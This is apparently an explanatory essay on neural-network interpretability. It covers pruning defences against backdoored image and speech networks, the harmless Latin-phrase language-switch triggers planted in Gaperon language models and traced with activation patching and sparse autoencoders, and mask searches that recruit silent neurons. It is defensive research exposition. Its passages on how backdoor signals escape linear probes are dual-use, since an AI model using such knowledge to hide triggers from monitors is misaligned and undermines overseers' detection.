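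Liu and colleagues found that the pruning went through roughly three phases. It first removed neurons that were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, which changed nothing. It then removed neurons that the trigger activated but clean inputs didn't, which weakened the backdoor without lowering clean accuracy. Finally, it removed neurons that were needed for clean inputs, clean accuracy fell, and the pruning stopped.

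Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, of which 60 never fire, 15 fire only on the trigger and 25 serve ordinary inputs. The backdoor would weaken between the 61st removal and the 75th, and clean accuracy would start to fall at the 76th. A defender without the trigger would see only the fall in clean accuracy, so the procedure can disable a backdoor without revealing which of the removed neurons belonged to it.

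The order of the first two phases is a little surprising. If the trigger neurons had zero activation on every clean input, they would tie with the neurons that never fire instead of ranking after them. The trigger neurons' average activations on clean inputs were presumably small but above zero.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on three backdoors copied from earlier work. They also tried fine-tuning (training the network a little further on clean data), both alone and after pruning. The percentages are the backdoors' success rates.

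| Task | Trigger and its effect | No defence | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising 1,283 faces | a pair of sunglasses; the network names one chosen person | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recognising spoken digits | a noise pattern; the network answers with the next digit | 77.0% | 13% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Classifying traffic signs | a Post-it note; the network gives any wrong class | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

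For the pruning-only results, they stopped pruning once clean accuracy dropped by more than 4%. With both steps, clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points, and for traffic signs it rose from 84.9% to 87.3%.

The backdoors failed abruptly once pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons, depending on the task. In a layer of 256 channels, like those in the speech and traffic-sign networks, that would be about 174 to 210 channels. Pruning therefore shows that a large group of quiet neurons contains something the backdoor depends on. It is much worse than comparing activations at finding a small set, because it is done without knowing the trigger.

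Fine-tuning alone did badly on two of the tasks, which Liu and colleagues attribute to dormant neurons. Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. When a ReLU neuron is silent on an input, no gradient reaches its incoming weights, and the gradients of its outgoing weights are zero because they are proportional to its activation. Training on clean data therefore doesn't change the weights into or out of a neuron that never fires on that data.

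The face network doesn't fit this explanation, since fine-tuning alone reduced its backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0%. Either its trigger neurons fired on some clean faces, or changes elsewhere in the network cancelled their effect.

The traffic-sign figures look worse than they are, because the success rate is one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered images to accuracy on clean ones. After both steps, the success rate was 28.8% and clean accuracy was 87.3%, so the network still classified about 62% of the signs with stickers correctly. Stickers also cause some errors in networks without a backdoor. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, a sticker lowered such a network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, which would count as a success rate of about 9%.

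The method assumes that trigger neurons and ordinary neurons are separate. Liu and colleagues themselves showed that this assumption can fail, using networks in which the same neurons served both purposes.

More recent evidence comes from spiking networks, whose neurons send out pulses when their accumulated input crosses a threshold and otherwise stay silent. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) pruned the last layer of spiking neurons before the output in backdoored networks covering six combinations of dataset and architecture. They started with the neurons that had the lowest firing rates on 2,000 clean samples and stopped when clean accuracy had fallen by four percentage points. The backdoor's success rate didn't change in three of the six cases. It fell by 12, 25 and 28 points in the others, but the standard errors over three training runs were 11, 14 and 27 points,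 so much of these falls may be due to chance.

Riaño and colleagues left out the fine-tuning step, so their result is evidence only against pruning without fine-tuning. They conclude that the network had learned the trigger with neurons that ordinary inputs also activate. That is the most natural explanation, although a failed pruning run can't identify those neurons.

### A language switch planted in Gaperon

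Gaperon is a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) planted two harmless triggers, each a phrase of three Latin words, in the pre-training data so that researchers could study them. One trigger makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other makes it continue in German.

The data contained 25,600 examples of each trigger. The trigger phrases made up about one in two million of the 24-billion-parameter model's training tokens, yet the model switched to French 99.3% of the time and to German 99.0% of the time. Switching languages is harmless and easy to measure.

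The Latin phrase might work through dedicated units, as the sticker seemed to, or through parts of the model that already control which language it writes. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, tested this with activation patching on attention heads, the parallel components of an attention layer. They added either the real trigger or a fake Latin phrase of the same length to the end of English passages, then replaced one head's output in the fake-trigger run with its average output under the real trigger. If a French continuation became more probable, the head carried information about the trigger.

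They repeated the test without any trigger, comparing French passages with the same passages in English, to find the heads that normally carry the output language. For each test they listed the ten heads with the largest effects. The two lists shared between three and six heads, depending on the model and the language. Lists drawn at random would have shared almost none.

Planting a trigger probably didn't create these heads, because many of the same ones were also identified using Italian and Spanish passages, for which the models have no trigger.

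Removing the shared heads gave less consistent results. It made German text harder for the models to predict than removing random heads did, both with and without the trigger. For French, it had almost no effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the large amount of French in the training data gave the models backup mechanisms for French. Such redundancy would make the heads look dispensable even if the models normally rely on them. The ablation alone can't distinguish this from the possibility that the heads matter less for French than the patching implied.

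Unlike the dormant sticker neurons, these heads carry information about the output language on ordinary French, German, Italian and Spanish text. A ranking by inactivity would be unlikely to pick them out if its reference set included those languages, though some of them might look idle if the set were only in English.

### From the Latin phrase to French words

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. They ran each prompt with the trigger intact, then with noise in place of the trigger's input vectors. Next they copied the activation of one component from the intact run into the corrupted run and calculated how much of the switch came back:

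$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{patched} - D_{corrupt}}{D_{intact} - D_{corrupt}} \times 100\%$$

Here *D* is the model's average score for a set of French tokens minus its average score for a set of English ones. *D* had a median of 5.5 with the trigger intact and was about −0.9 with the noise. A patch that raised *D* from −0.9 to 3.1 would recover 4.0 of the 6.4-point difference, or 62.5%.

The mechanism has three phases. In layers 3 to 7 (counting from zero), attention heads combine the trigger's nine tokens into the vector at the last position of the prompt. Many heads contribute. No single head recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together recovered only 20–25%. The order of tokens within each word matters much more than the order of the words. The model preferred French on 98% of prompts with the intact trigger, but shuffling the tokens reduced this to 12%.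 Most rearrangements of the words worked at least 96% of the time, and even full reversal worked 69.8% of the time.

In the second phase, from layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays in the residual stream at the last position. No MLP block in these layers pushed the output towards French. The attention block in layer 17 recovered 22% of the effect on average, but the amount varied so much between prompts that Kulumba and colleagues couldn't tell what the block did.

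In the third phase, the last layer's MLP block turns the signal into higher scores for French tokens. Restoring only this block's output recovered about 62% of the effect.

Linear probes, simple classifiers that read the activations, can miss the second phase. Kulumba and colleagues trained one for each layer to distinguish French from English. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer. On English text followed by the trigger, they gave French a probability near zero through most of the middle and late layers, and the probability rose to about 1 only at the very end. But replacing the vector at the last position with its corrupted version, at any layer, stopped the switch to French, so the vector carried information about the switch that the probes couldn't read.

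A linear probe computes a score *w*·*x* + *c* from an activation vector *x*. If the trigger adds a vector *t* to *x*, the score changes by *w*·*t*, which is zero when *t* is perpendicular to *w*. For example, suppose *w* = (1, 0) and *c* = 0. The vectors (−2, 0) and (−2, 3) both score −2, which the probe classifies as English, although a later layer that uses the second coordinate can tell them apart. The probes were trained only on ordinary French and English sentences, so nothing in their training pushed *w* toward a direction that only the trigger affects.

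Kulumba and colleagues' experiments show that a signal can control the output language even when probes trained on ordinary text fail to detect it. They also describe the signal as orthogonal to the model's French–English direction, but this is hard to establish because, in their measurements between layers 16 and 29, the difference between French and English sentences varied too much from pair to pair to define a stable direction.

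They also checked whether the noise had distorted the results, since it made the model produce garbage in six of ten test cases. When they instead replaced the trigger with common English words, most of the main recovery figures changed by no more than about three percentage points. The exception was layer 3, where restoring the last position recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with ordinary words, probably because noise left later heads with nothing usable to combine.

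Corrupting the last position still removed about 95% of the switch when the replacement was ordinary words. This is not a very precise localisation, because the vector at that position has 4,096 coordinates and carries everything else the model needs to choose its next word. Corrupting it could also turn the output into nonsense.

### Detecting the trigger and controlling the switch

To separate the trigger's signal from everything else in that vector, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few learned features:

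$$x \approx b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

where *b* is a constant, *hⱼ* is the strength of feature *j* and *dⱼ* is its direction. This looks like the formula for an MLP block's output, but the features belong to the autoencoder. The direction of a feature can involve every coordinate of the vector, and the model itself contains no unit that corresponds to it.

Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on the attention layers, the MLP blocks and the residual stream of the two smaller models. They searched for features that fired on the last token of the trigger but not on ordinary text or requests for translation. Including translation requests helped exclude features that respond only to a change of language. They graded each feature by its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that were correct with the share of triggers it caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

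They then tested whether the features controlled the switch. In the ablation test, they set the selected features to zero and passed the reconstructed vector to the rest of the model. In the steering test, they added a feature's direction to the activations on English prompts without a trigger.

At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, all three places yielded features with a perfect F1 score for the French trigger, but features that detected the trigger did not reliably control the output. Adding one perfect detector in the attention layer to untriggered prompts produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the features selected in that run didn't weaken the trigger. Features in the residual stream controlled the output much better. In the strongest run, the trigger produced French 82% of the time after the autoencoder reconstructed the vector, and 3% of the time after Antoun and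 colleagues removed the selected features. Adding one of those features to untriggered prompts produced French 89% of the time.

These are the best results from a search over many autoencoders, so a typical one would do worse. The fall from 82% to 3% is still informative because both measurements include the reconstruction error and differ only in the selected features.

Switching to German was easier to suppress than to induce. In one run, removing the selected features reduced the switching rate from 92% to zero. But with one autoencoder per layer, adding a single feature produced German on at most 1% of untriggered prompts. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to German making up less than 1% of the training data.

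Another of their experiments suggests that the choice of feature matters too. They trained autoencoders on text with every trigger removed. At layer 15, one feature produced German on 93% of untriggered prompts, and the best French feature produced French on 91%. These were probably general language features, since the autoencoders they came from destroyed most or all of the trigger's effect when they reconstructed the vector. After reconstruction, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German one never worked, so ablation had little or nothing left to suppress.

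This experiment was meant to imitate an investigator who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger. The imitation was only partial, because Antoun and colleagues used triggered prompts to choose the features. They still conclude that finding how a trigger produces its effect requires comparisons that include the trigger, as it did for Gu and colleagues in 2017.

Some features reflect the switch to French without controlling it. In the final layer's residual stream, the best French detector fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its firings were on those prompts. Removing the selected features there raised the rate of French output from 71% to 77% instead of lowering it. Earlier layers had already determined that the output would be French, and these features mostly reflected that.

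None of these studies traced Gaperon's switch to individual neurons. Lasnier and colleagues found attention heads, Kulumba and colleagues found a position in the prompt and one whole MLP block, and Antoun and colleagues found learned features, which are directions in activation space. Like the sticker neurons, the best of those features are almost silent on ordinary text, fire on the trigger and affect the output.

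A feature can be dormant in this way even if no unit of the model is. For example, changing each of the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream by 0.1 adds a vector of length 6.4. That could take a learned feature from zero to strongly active while every coordinate stayed within its usual range, so a search for inactive units would miss it.

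## Masks that recruit silent neurons in VGG-16

A mask can activate quiet neurons without the change to the input that a backdoor trigger needs, because switching off some neurons changes what later neurons receive. A search that keeps a few neurons and sets the rest to zero may therefore return neurons that were inactive in the original network. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happens in VGG-16.

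They wanted the neurons behind the network's response to a single image, not a whole class. The usual way to find them is to solve what they call the pruning objective:

$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^N} \; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x),\; F(x;\, m \odot a)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i m_i \le \kappa$$

Here *F(x)* is the response to image *x*, *a* lists the activations of all *N* neurons, *m* ⊙ *a* is the same list with the masked neurons set to zero, *L* measures how far the two responses differ, and *κ* is the largest number of neurons the mask may keep. Zeroing a neuron in one layer changes the activations in the next. The objective compares only the final responses, so the kept neurons can have different activations than they had in the original run.

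### Gates instead of a binary mask

There are too many binary masks to try them all. Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, replaced each 0-or-1 entry with a gate, a number *λ* ≥ 0 that multiplies a channel's activations. For each image, their method, distillation-guided routing, minimises

$$-\sum_c p_c \log q_c \;+\; \gamma \sum_k |\lambda_k|$$

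where *p_c* is the probability that the original network assigns to class *c*, and *q_c* is the probability that the gated network assigns to it. The first term is smallest when the two networks agree, even if the original answer is wrong. The second is an L1 penalty, which adds up the gates and pushes each one towards zero with the same force *γ*. A gate stays open only if closing it further would raise the first term by more than it saves on the second. (An L0 penalty would count the open gates instead, but a count has no useful gradient.)

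Wang and colleagues started from the intact network, with every gate set to 1, and took 30 gradient steps per image. Among the steps that preserved the network's top answer, they chose the one with the lowest loss. They let gates rise as high as 10 to compensate for activity lost elsewhere. Because some channels may be amplified, the result is not strictly a part of the original network.

On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the method kept an average of 13.5% of VGG-16's channels. The correct class was among the gated network's top five predictions 88.5% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the full network. Two greedy searches, which removed the smallest weights or the least active channels until the top prediction changed, kept about 89% of the channels.

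Wang and colleagues then zeroed the channels with the largest gates in the full network. Zeroing the top 1% of the selected channels, which would be about six of VGG-16's 4,224, lowered accuracy by 34%. Zeroing all the selected channels brought it close to zero, so the selection includes channels that the network needs. But it could also include any number of silent channels without affecting these results, because zeroing a silent channel changes nothing.

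### Two masks for one output

A network with four neurons is enough to show how a silent neuron can satisfy the pruning objective. Suppose the first layer contains *a₁* and *a₂*, which both equal 1 on some input. The second layer contains *b₁* = ReLU(*a₁*) and *b₂* = ReLU(*a₁* − *a₂*), and the output is *b₁* + *b₂*. In the original run, *a₂* cancels *a₁*, so *b₂* is silent and the output comes entirely from *b₁*. A search for the best two neurons has two solutions:

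| Neurons kept | *a₁* | *a₂* | *b₁* | *b₂* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all four | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *a₁* and *b₁* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *a₁* and *b₂* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Keeping *a₁* and *b₂* reproduces the output exactly, although *b₂* contributed nothing to it in the original run. The mask removed *a₂*, whose inhibition had kept *b₂* silent.

Mean ablation would only partly solve this. If *a₂* equals 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.5, so a mask that keeps *a₁* and *b₂* still activates *b₂*, though only at 0.5. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) warns that circuits found with zero or mean ablation can reflect compensation for the missing parts instead of the model's normal mechanism.

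The same effect can be useful in training. In *Synaptic Stripping*, Whitaker and Whitley (2023) looked for neurons that were silent on an entire validation set. After each round of training, they deleted the most negative 10% of the weights into each dead neuron. This reduced the number of dead neurons at the end of training from 1,010 to three in a network with two layers of 1,024 neurons. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 53.9% to 54.4%. The revived neurons also kept training, so deletion alone may not explain the full recovery. Still, deleting inhibitory weights can evidently revive neurons that no input in a large dataset activates.

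### How many of the kept neurons had been silent

To show that the problem can occur in a real classifier, Khakzar and colleagues designed a greedy search that favours silent neurons. It scores every neuron by the absolute value of its activation times its gradient, removes the neuron with the lowest nonzero score, recomputes the scores and repeats. Silent neurons score zero, so the search keeps them, whereas an ordinary version would remove them first. As the search removes active neurons that contribute weakly, some of the silent neurons are no longer inhibited and become active.

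Khakzar and colleagues ran the search on 1,000 ImageNet images and kept 10% of the neurons, a sparsity of 90%. About 69% of the kept neurons were silent on the same image in the original network. The paper calls these neurons "dead", but it checks them on one image at a time, so they may well fire on other images.

The 69% shows that such masks exist, but it doesn't show that researchers are likely to find them by accident. The search is designed to protect silent neurons, and a ReLU network leaves many neurons silent on any one image, so even a random selection would include some. Distillation-guided routing is a fairer test because it wasn't designed to find silent neurons. When Khakzar and colleagues started its gates at 1, about 8% of the neurons it ranked in the top 10% had been silent. When they started the gates at random values between 0 and 1, the selection moved further from the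 originally active neurons.

The gradients probably explain why the starting values matter. A small change in a gate has an effect proportional to the activation it multiplies. If all gates start at 1, the first pass matches the original run, so only the penalty moves the gates of silent neurons. With Wang and colleagues' step size and momentum, such a gate would reach zero on the 29th of the 30 steps. Until then it is partly open, and if closing other gates activates its neuron, that neuron can start to affect the response and keep its gate open. With random starting gates, even the first pass differs from the original run, so neurons that were silent in the original run can be active from the beginning.

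The different pruning searches also selected sets of neurons that didn't overlap, according to a poster by Khakzar and colleagues, who infer that many sets satisfy the pruning objective. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) formally defines this "non-uniqueness" for language models. A model's circuits for a task are non-unique if two different circuits both come within a set tolerance of the full model's performance, and strongly non-unique if those two circuits also overlap little. Overlap is the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. If we count neurons instead of connections, the two solutions in the four-neuron network have an overlap of 1/3.

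Finding two different sets doesn't prove that either contains silent neurons. The redundant dog neurons A and B from the first section also give two solutions, and both are active in the original run.

Khakzar and colleagues therefore used feature visualisation to investigate what the selected neurons respond to. This technique starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to increase a chosen output. They first generated images that maximised the class response of a network restricted to the selected neurons. For a picture of figs, with 98% of neurons removed, the neurons chosen by their contribution to the response produced recognisable figs. The pruning methods produced noise-like images, except for routing with gates started at 1.

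In a second check, they visualised the top selected neuron in the last convolutional layer, this time using the whole network. For a picture of a bird, the neuron selected by contribution responded to a bird's eye, and the one selected by routing with gates started at 1 responded to feathers. The neurons selected by the other pruning methods had no visible relation to the picture.

These checks rely on judging a few examples by eye. They are also somewhat biased towards selection by contribution, which chooses only neurons that are active on the picture and therefore likely to respond to something in it. The noise still shows that a mask can preserve the network's answer to a picture of figs while retaining almost nothing recognisable about figs.

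### Selecting neurons by contribution

Khakzar and colleagues propose dropping the pruning objective and ranking neurons by how much they contributed to the original response. One of their two scores, the familiar activation times gradient, can fail when neurons are redundant. Suppose the dog score equals the sum of neurons A and B, capped at 1, and both neurons equal 1. A small change in either neuron then has no effect on the dog score, so both neurons' gradients, and therefore their contribution scores, are zero.

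The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this by averaging a neuron's effect over every combination of other neurons that might be present:

$$\mathrm{Shapley}_j = \sum_{C} \frac{|C|!\,(N-|C|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[F(C \cup \{j\}) - F(C)\big]$$

Here *N* is the number of neurons in the layer, *C* runs over all sets of neurons in that layer without *j*, and *F(C)* is the response when only the neurons in *C* keep their activations. Adding A to an empty layer raises the dog score by 1, and adding it when B is present raises the score by 0. A gets the average, ½, and so does B.

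An exact calculation for one neuron in a layer of 512 would require 2⁵¹¹ combinations. Khakzar and colleagues instead approximate the Shapley value with integrated gradients, their other score. They scale the layer's activations from zero up to their actual values, average the gradient along the way, and multiply by the neuron's activation:

$$c_j = a_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha a)}{\partial a_j}\, d\alpha$$

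In the dog example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path, until the sum reaches 1, and 0 for the second half, so each neuron also gets ½ with this method. The scores in a layer always add up to the change in the response when the whole layer is set to zero, so Khakzar and colleagues can compare neurons from different layers. They used 50 steps along the path, whereas activation times gradient takes only one pass.

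A silent neuron scores zero on all three measures. Activation times gradient and integrated gradients both multiply by the activation, which is zero. The Shapley value is zero because removing a neuron whose activation is already zero changes nothing, whatever the other neurons in the layer do. Selection by contribution therefore returned no silent neurons because of how the measures are defined, and this is not an experimental finding.

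This holds for the Shapley value only because the combinations stay within one layer, which leaves the earlier layers intact. If the combinations were drawn from all four neurons of the small network, *b₂* would get 1/6, since adding it to *a₁* alone raises the output from 0 to 1. The restriction makes sense for a researcher who wants to know what the network did on this input, because removing neurons from earlier layers could activate neurons that did nothing.

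Khakzar and colleagues avoided the same problem when they used the selected neurons to mark the important pixels of an image. They replaced each of the other neurons with a constant equal to its original activation instead of zero. Every neuron then keeps its original value on that image, so no silent neuron can become active. But the response also stays the same whichever neurons the researcher selects, so this replacement cannot test whether a set is sufficient.

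To evaluate the pixel maps, Khakzar and colleagues deleted the pixels marked as most important, retrained the network on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. Lower accuracy means that a map found more of the pixels needed for classification. On CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged over different amounts of deletion was 0.574 for maps based on integrated gradients of neurons and 0.741 for maps that applied integrated gradients directly to pixels. This supports scoring neurons instead of pixels, but it doesn't compare contribution with pruning, since they made no such maps from the pruned sets.

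Neurons selected by contribution also may not work together. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared two ways of choosing connections in language models. One ranked connections by a score based on integrated gradients and kept the highest. The other, ACDC, removed connections whose individual replacement barely changed the output. In models with more than 160 million parameters, the highest-ranked connections recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC sets of the same size recovered 79–99%. Ranking can keep important connections but omit the ones that link them, leaving disconnected pieces.

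A neuron's silence can also matter when its score is zero. On another input to the four-neuron network, *a₁* is 1 and *a₂* is 0, so *b₁* and *b₂* both fire and the output is 2. If *a₂* were 1, the output would be only 1, so its silence matters as much as the activity of *b₂*. Yet every contribution score gives *a₂* zero. The same would happen to a neuron in a real classifier that signals a missing concept, like those Hesse and colleagues studied.

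Comparing many inputs can show that a neuron's silence carries information. In *NeuCEPT*, Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) studied the pictures that Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier, identifies as goldfish. They worked backwards from the output, looking in each layer for the neurons that carry the most information about those selected in the next. One of these neurons fired on one group of goldfish pictures but not on another, and the two groups seem to be single fish and shoals. The neuron wasn't among the most active for the class, so a ranking by average activation would have missed it. They found a similar neuron for bees.

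The neuron's silence on a picture therefore carries information about which group the picture belongs to. It is less certain that the classifier uses this information, and Vu and colleagues warn that being able to separate inputs by their activations doesn't establish a mechanism.

### Comparing activations with and without the mask

A researcher can check for recruited neurons by running the network twice on the same input, with and without the mask, and comparing the activation of every kept neuron. In the four-neuron network, *b₂* goes from 0 without the mask to 1 with it, so the mask must have activated it. A kept neuron that is silent in both runs contributes nothing to the masked output under zero ablation, so the researcher can drop it. If a neuron is active in both runs, the comparison should cover many inputs, because the mask may have changed what the neuron responds to.

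This check can find errors that tests of necessity and sufficiency miss. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) applied both tests to small models that OpenAI trained on Python code. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they learned a mask that selects neurons and other single coordinates, which they call nodes. Replacing the unselected nodes with their means preserved performance, and removing only the selected nodes badly damaged it.

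That is stronger evidence than the pruning objective provides, but the set of *a₁* and *b₂* would pass both tests. Keeping only these two gives the correct output of 1. Removing only these two gives 0, because *b₁* depends on *a₁*. The set is therefore necessary and sufficient, even though *b₂* was silent in the original run.

A replication of this work, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, compared activations in the masked and original versions of models trained on short stories. One task was to predict "him" or "her" from the first name in a sentence. One node responded to female names with negative activations in the masked model, but to male names with positive activations in the original. Another node distinguished questions from statements only when the mask was in place. Checking whether the nodes were active in the original model would not have revealed either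 change.

The replication also applied the mask search to a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". About 30 nodes were enough for an accuracy above 95%, compared with about ten for choosing the correct pronoun. The pronoun task needed fewer nodes, but because the search can also produce nonsense behaviour from a few dozen, its success is weak evidence that the model normally uses the nodes it found to choose pronouns.

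These masks set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their means, so the results are less direct evidence against the original circuits. The replication had switched to zeros because they usually gave smaller circuits. According to the replication, means might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 more nodes for the pronoun task.

In a comment on the replication, a researcher who had seen similar problems suggests removing randomly or adversarially chosen subsets of the other nodes, instead of always removing all of them. The four-neuron network shows why this helps. If the selected set is *a₁* and *b₂*, removing only *b₁* on the original input leaves *a₂* in place, so *b₂* stays silent and the output falls to 0. The more plausible set of *a₁* and *b₁* also fails, because removing only *a₂* activates *b₂* and raises the output to 2. The smallest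 set that always gives an output of 1 is *a₁*, *b₁* and *a₂*, where the only effect of *a₂* is to keep *b₂* silent.

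## A learned mask for verb agreement in an LSTM

The masks in VGG-16 could activate silent neurons because they set most of the network to zero. Overwriting only a few units disturbs a network much less. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to grammar in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, looking for a small group of units that, when overwritten, switches a language model's preference from "greets" to "greet" or the reverse.

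The model was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common architecture for language models before the transformer. It reads a sentence one word at a time. At each word *t*, every unit updates a memory value *C* and sends out an activation *h*:

$$C_t = f_t\, C_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{C}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(C_t)$$

*C̃* is new information, with values between −1 and 1, and *f*, *i* and *o* are gates with values between 0 and 1. The forget gate *f* sets how much old memory the unit keeps, the input gate *i* sets how much new information it stores, and the output gate *o* sets how much it passes on. A unit can store whether a subject was singular or plural by keeping *f* near 1 and *i* near 0 until the verb arrives. Unlike a ReLU neuron, whose lowest activation is zero, the unit always has an activation between −1 and 1, so zero is the middle of its range.

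This LSTM had two layers of 650 units. It had learned to predict words from Wikipedia text, without any special training in grammar.

### Units 776 and 988

Two years earlier, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues had searched the same model one unit at a time in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019). They set each unit's activation to zero and checked whether the model still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They built their test sentences from templates. In the hardest ones, a noun between the subject and the verb differed in number from the subject, as in "the boys near the car greet the guy".

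Two units in the second layer stood out because removing either one made the model much worse at choosing the right verb form. Removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 48.0% when a singular noun followed a plural subject, and removing unit 988 lowered it from 87.2% to 54.2% when a plural noun followed a singular subject. Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. Each unit encodes its grammatical number as a negative value. Unit 988's input gate opens only for singular subjects, so the unit probably stays near zero on plural ones, where setting it to zero would change little.

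Lakretz and colleagues also found that unit 1150 seems to control this memory. It stays active from the subject to the verb, and its unusually strong connections push the forget gates of units 776 and 988 towards 1 and their input gates towards 0.

On easy sentences, such as "the boy probably greets the guy", ablating any single unit did not lower accuracy much, because the model encoded the subject's number in several places. Ten other units in the second layer tracked the number of the most recent noun, and removing all ten lowered accuracy on easy sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten. This is a milder version of the redundancy between neurons A and B in the first section.

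### Learning the mask and the replacement values

De Cao and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this kind of search. Testing units one at a time misses groups, and setting a unit to zero may not switch its function off. They therefore learned both which units to overwrite and what values to give them:

$$h' = (1 - m)\odot h + m \odot b$$

This mask reverses the convention of the earlier ones, so an entry *mᵢ* = 1 replaces unit *i*'s activation with the learned value *bᵢ*, and an entry of 0 leaves it unchanged. One set of values is used to turn singular verbs into plural ones and another to do the reverse, and each set is the same for every sentence. The model's own weights stay fixed.

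No dataset lists the right units to change, so training needs an indirect goal. De Cao and colleagues minimised the ratio between the probabilities of the two verb forms, with a limit *K* on the number of units:

$$\min_{m,b} \sum_x R(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i m_i \le K, \qquad R(x) = \frac{p(\text{form the model preferred})}{p(\text{other form})}$$

If the model gives "greets" a probability of 0.03 and "greet" 0.01, the ratio is 3. If the intervention changes these probabilities to 0.01 and 0.02, the ratio is 0.5. Any ratio below 1 counts as a successful flip, though lowering it further still improves the training objective.

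A Lagrangian turns the limit into a price *λ* on each overwritten unit:

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \min_{m,b}\; \sum_x R(x) + \lambda \Big(\sum_i m_i - K\Big)$$

Training adjusts *m* and *b* to lower this total and *λ* to raise it. While the mask exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and *λ* grows, which increases the penalty for each extra unit. Once the mask is within the limit, *λ* falls again.

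The mask is harder to train because its entries can't change gradually and the limit on their number acts as an L0 penalty, which has no useful gradient.

De Cao and colleagues borrowed a solution from Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, who had developed it to remove parts of a network during training. Each mask entry becomes a random number whose distribution can change smoothly. To draw one, the computer picks *u* uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculates

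$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \theta}{\tau}\right), \qquad z = \min\big(1,\, \max(0,\; s\,(r - l) + l)\big)$$

The sigmoid function *σ* maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The next step stretches that range slightly, so that it runs from *l* to *r*, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Training adjusts *θ*, which controls how likely the mask entry is to be open or closed. The temperature *τ* controls how strongly the values cluster near 0 and 1.

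For example, take *θ* = 0, *τ* = 0.5, *l* = −0.1 and *r* = 1.1. A draw of *u* = 0.2 gives *s* = 0.06, which stretches to −0.03 and clips to exactly 0. A draw of *u* = 0.6 gives a mask value of 0.73, and *u* = 0.9 gives exactly 1. About 23% of draws give a mask value of 0, another 23% give 1, and the rest fall in between.

This distribution, the Hard Concrete, solves both problems. Draws between 0 and 1 let gradients reach *θ*, and exact zeros let the model run with some units untouched. The probability that an entry is not zero has a simple formula, *σ*(*θ* − *τ* log(−*l*/*r*)), which gives about 0.77 in the example. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of nonzero entries, a smooth quantity that training can reduce.

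After training, De Cao and colleagues rounded each entry to 1 if its expected value was above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. To keep the rounding from changing the result much, they limited how often entries could fall strictly between 0 and 1 during training.

The last ingredient protects the model's other predictions. It adds a penalty equal to the average KL divergence between the model's word predictions before and after the intervention:

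$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{original}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\text{changed}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

where *T* is the number of positions in the sentence and *x_<t* is the text before position *t*.

### How many units it took

De Cao and colleagues trained the mask on 11,000 of Lakretz and colleagues' template sentences and tested it on 1,000 others. They tried overwriting the units either only at the subject or at every word before the verb. In a second task, they tried to switch the model's preferred pronoun between "he" and "she" in sentences such as "The economist [verb] because she". The first two columns of figures are for masks trained with the KL penalty.

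| Task | Where units change | Decisions flipped | Units | KL without penalty | KL with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number | subject only | 88.8% | 5.0 | 0.034 | 0.032 |
| Verb number | every word | 99.3% | 3.3 | 0.208 | 0.075 |
| Pronoun | subject only | 95.8% | 5.7 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Pronoun | every word | 100% | 3.3 | 0.104 | 0.075 |

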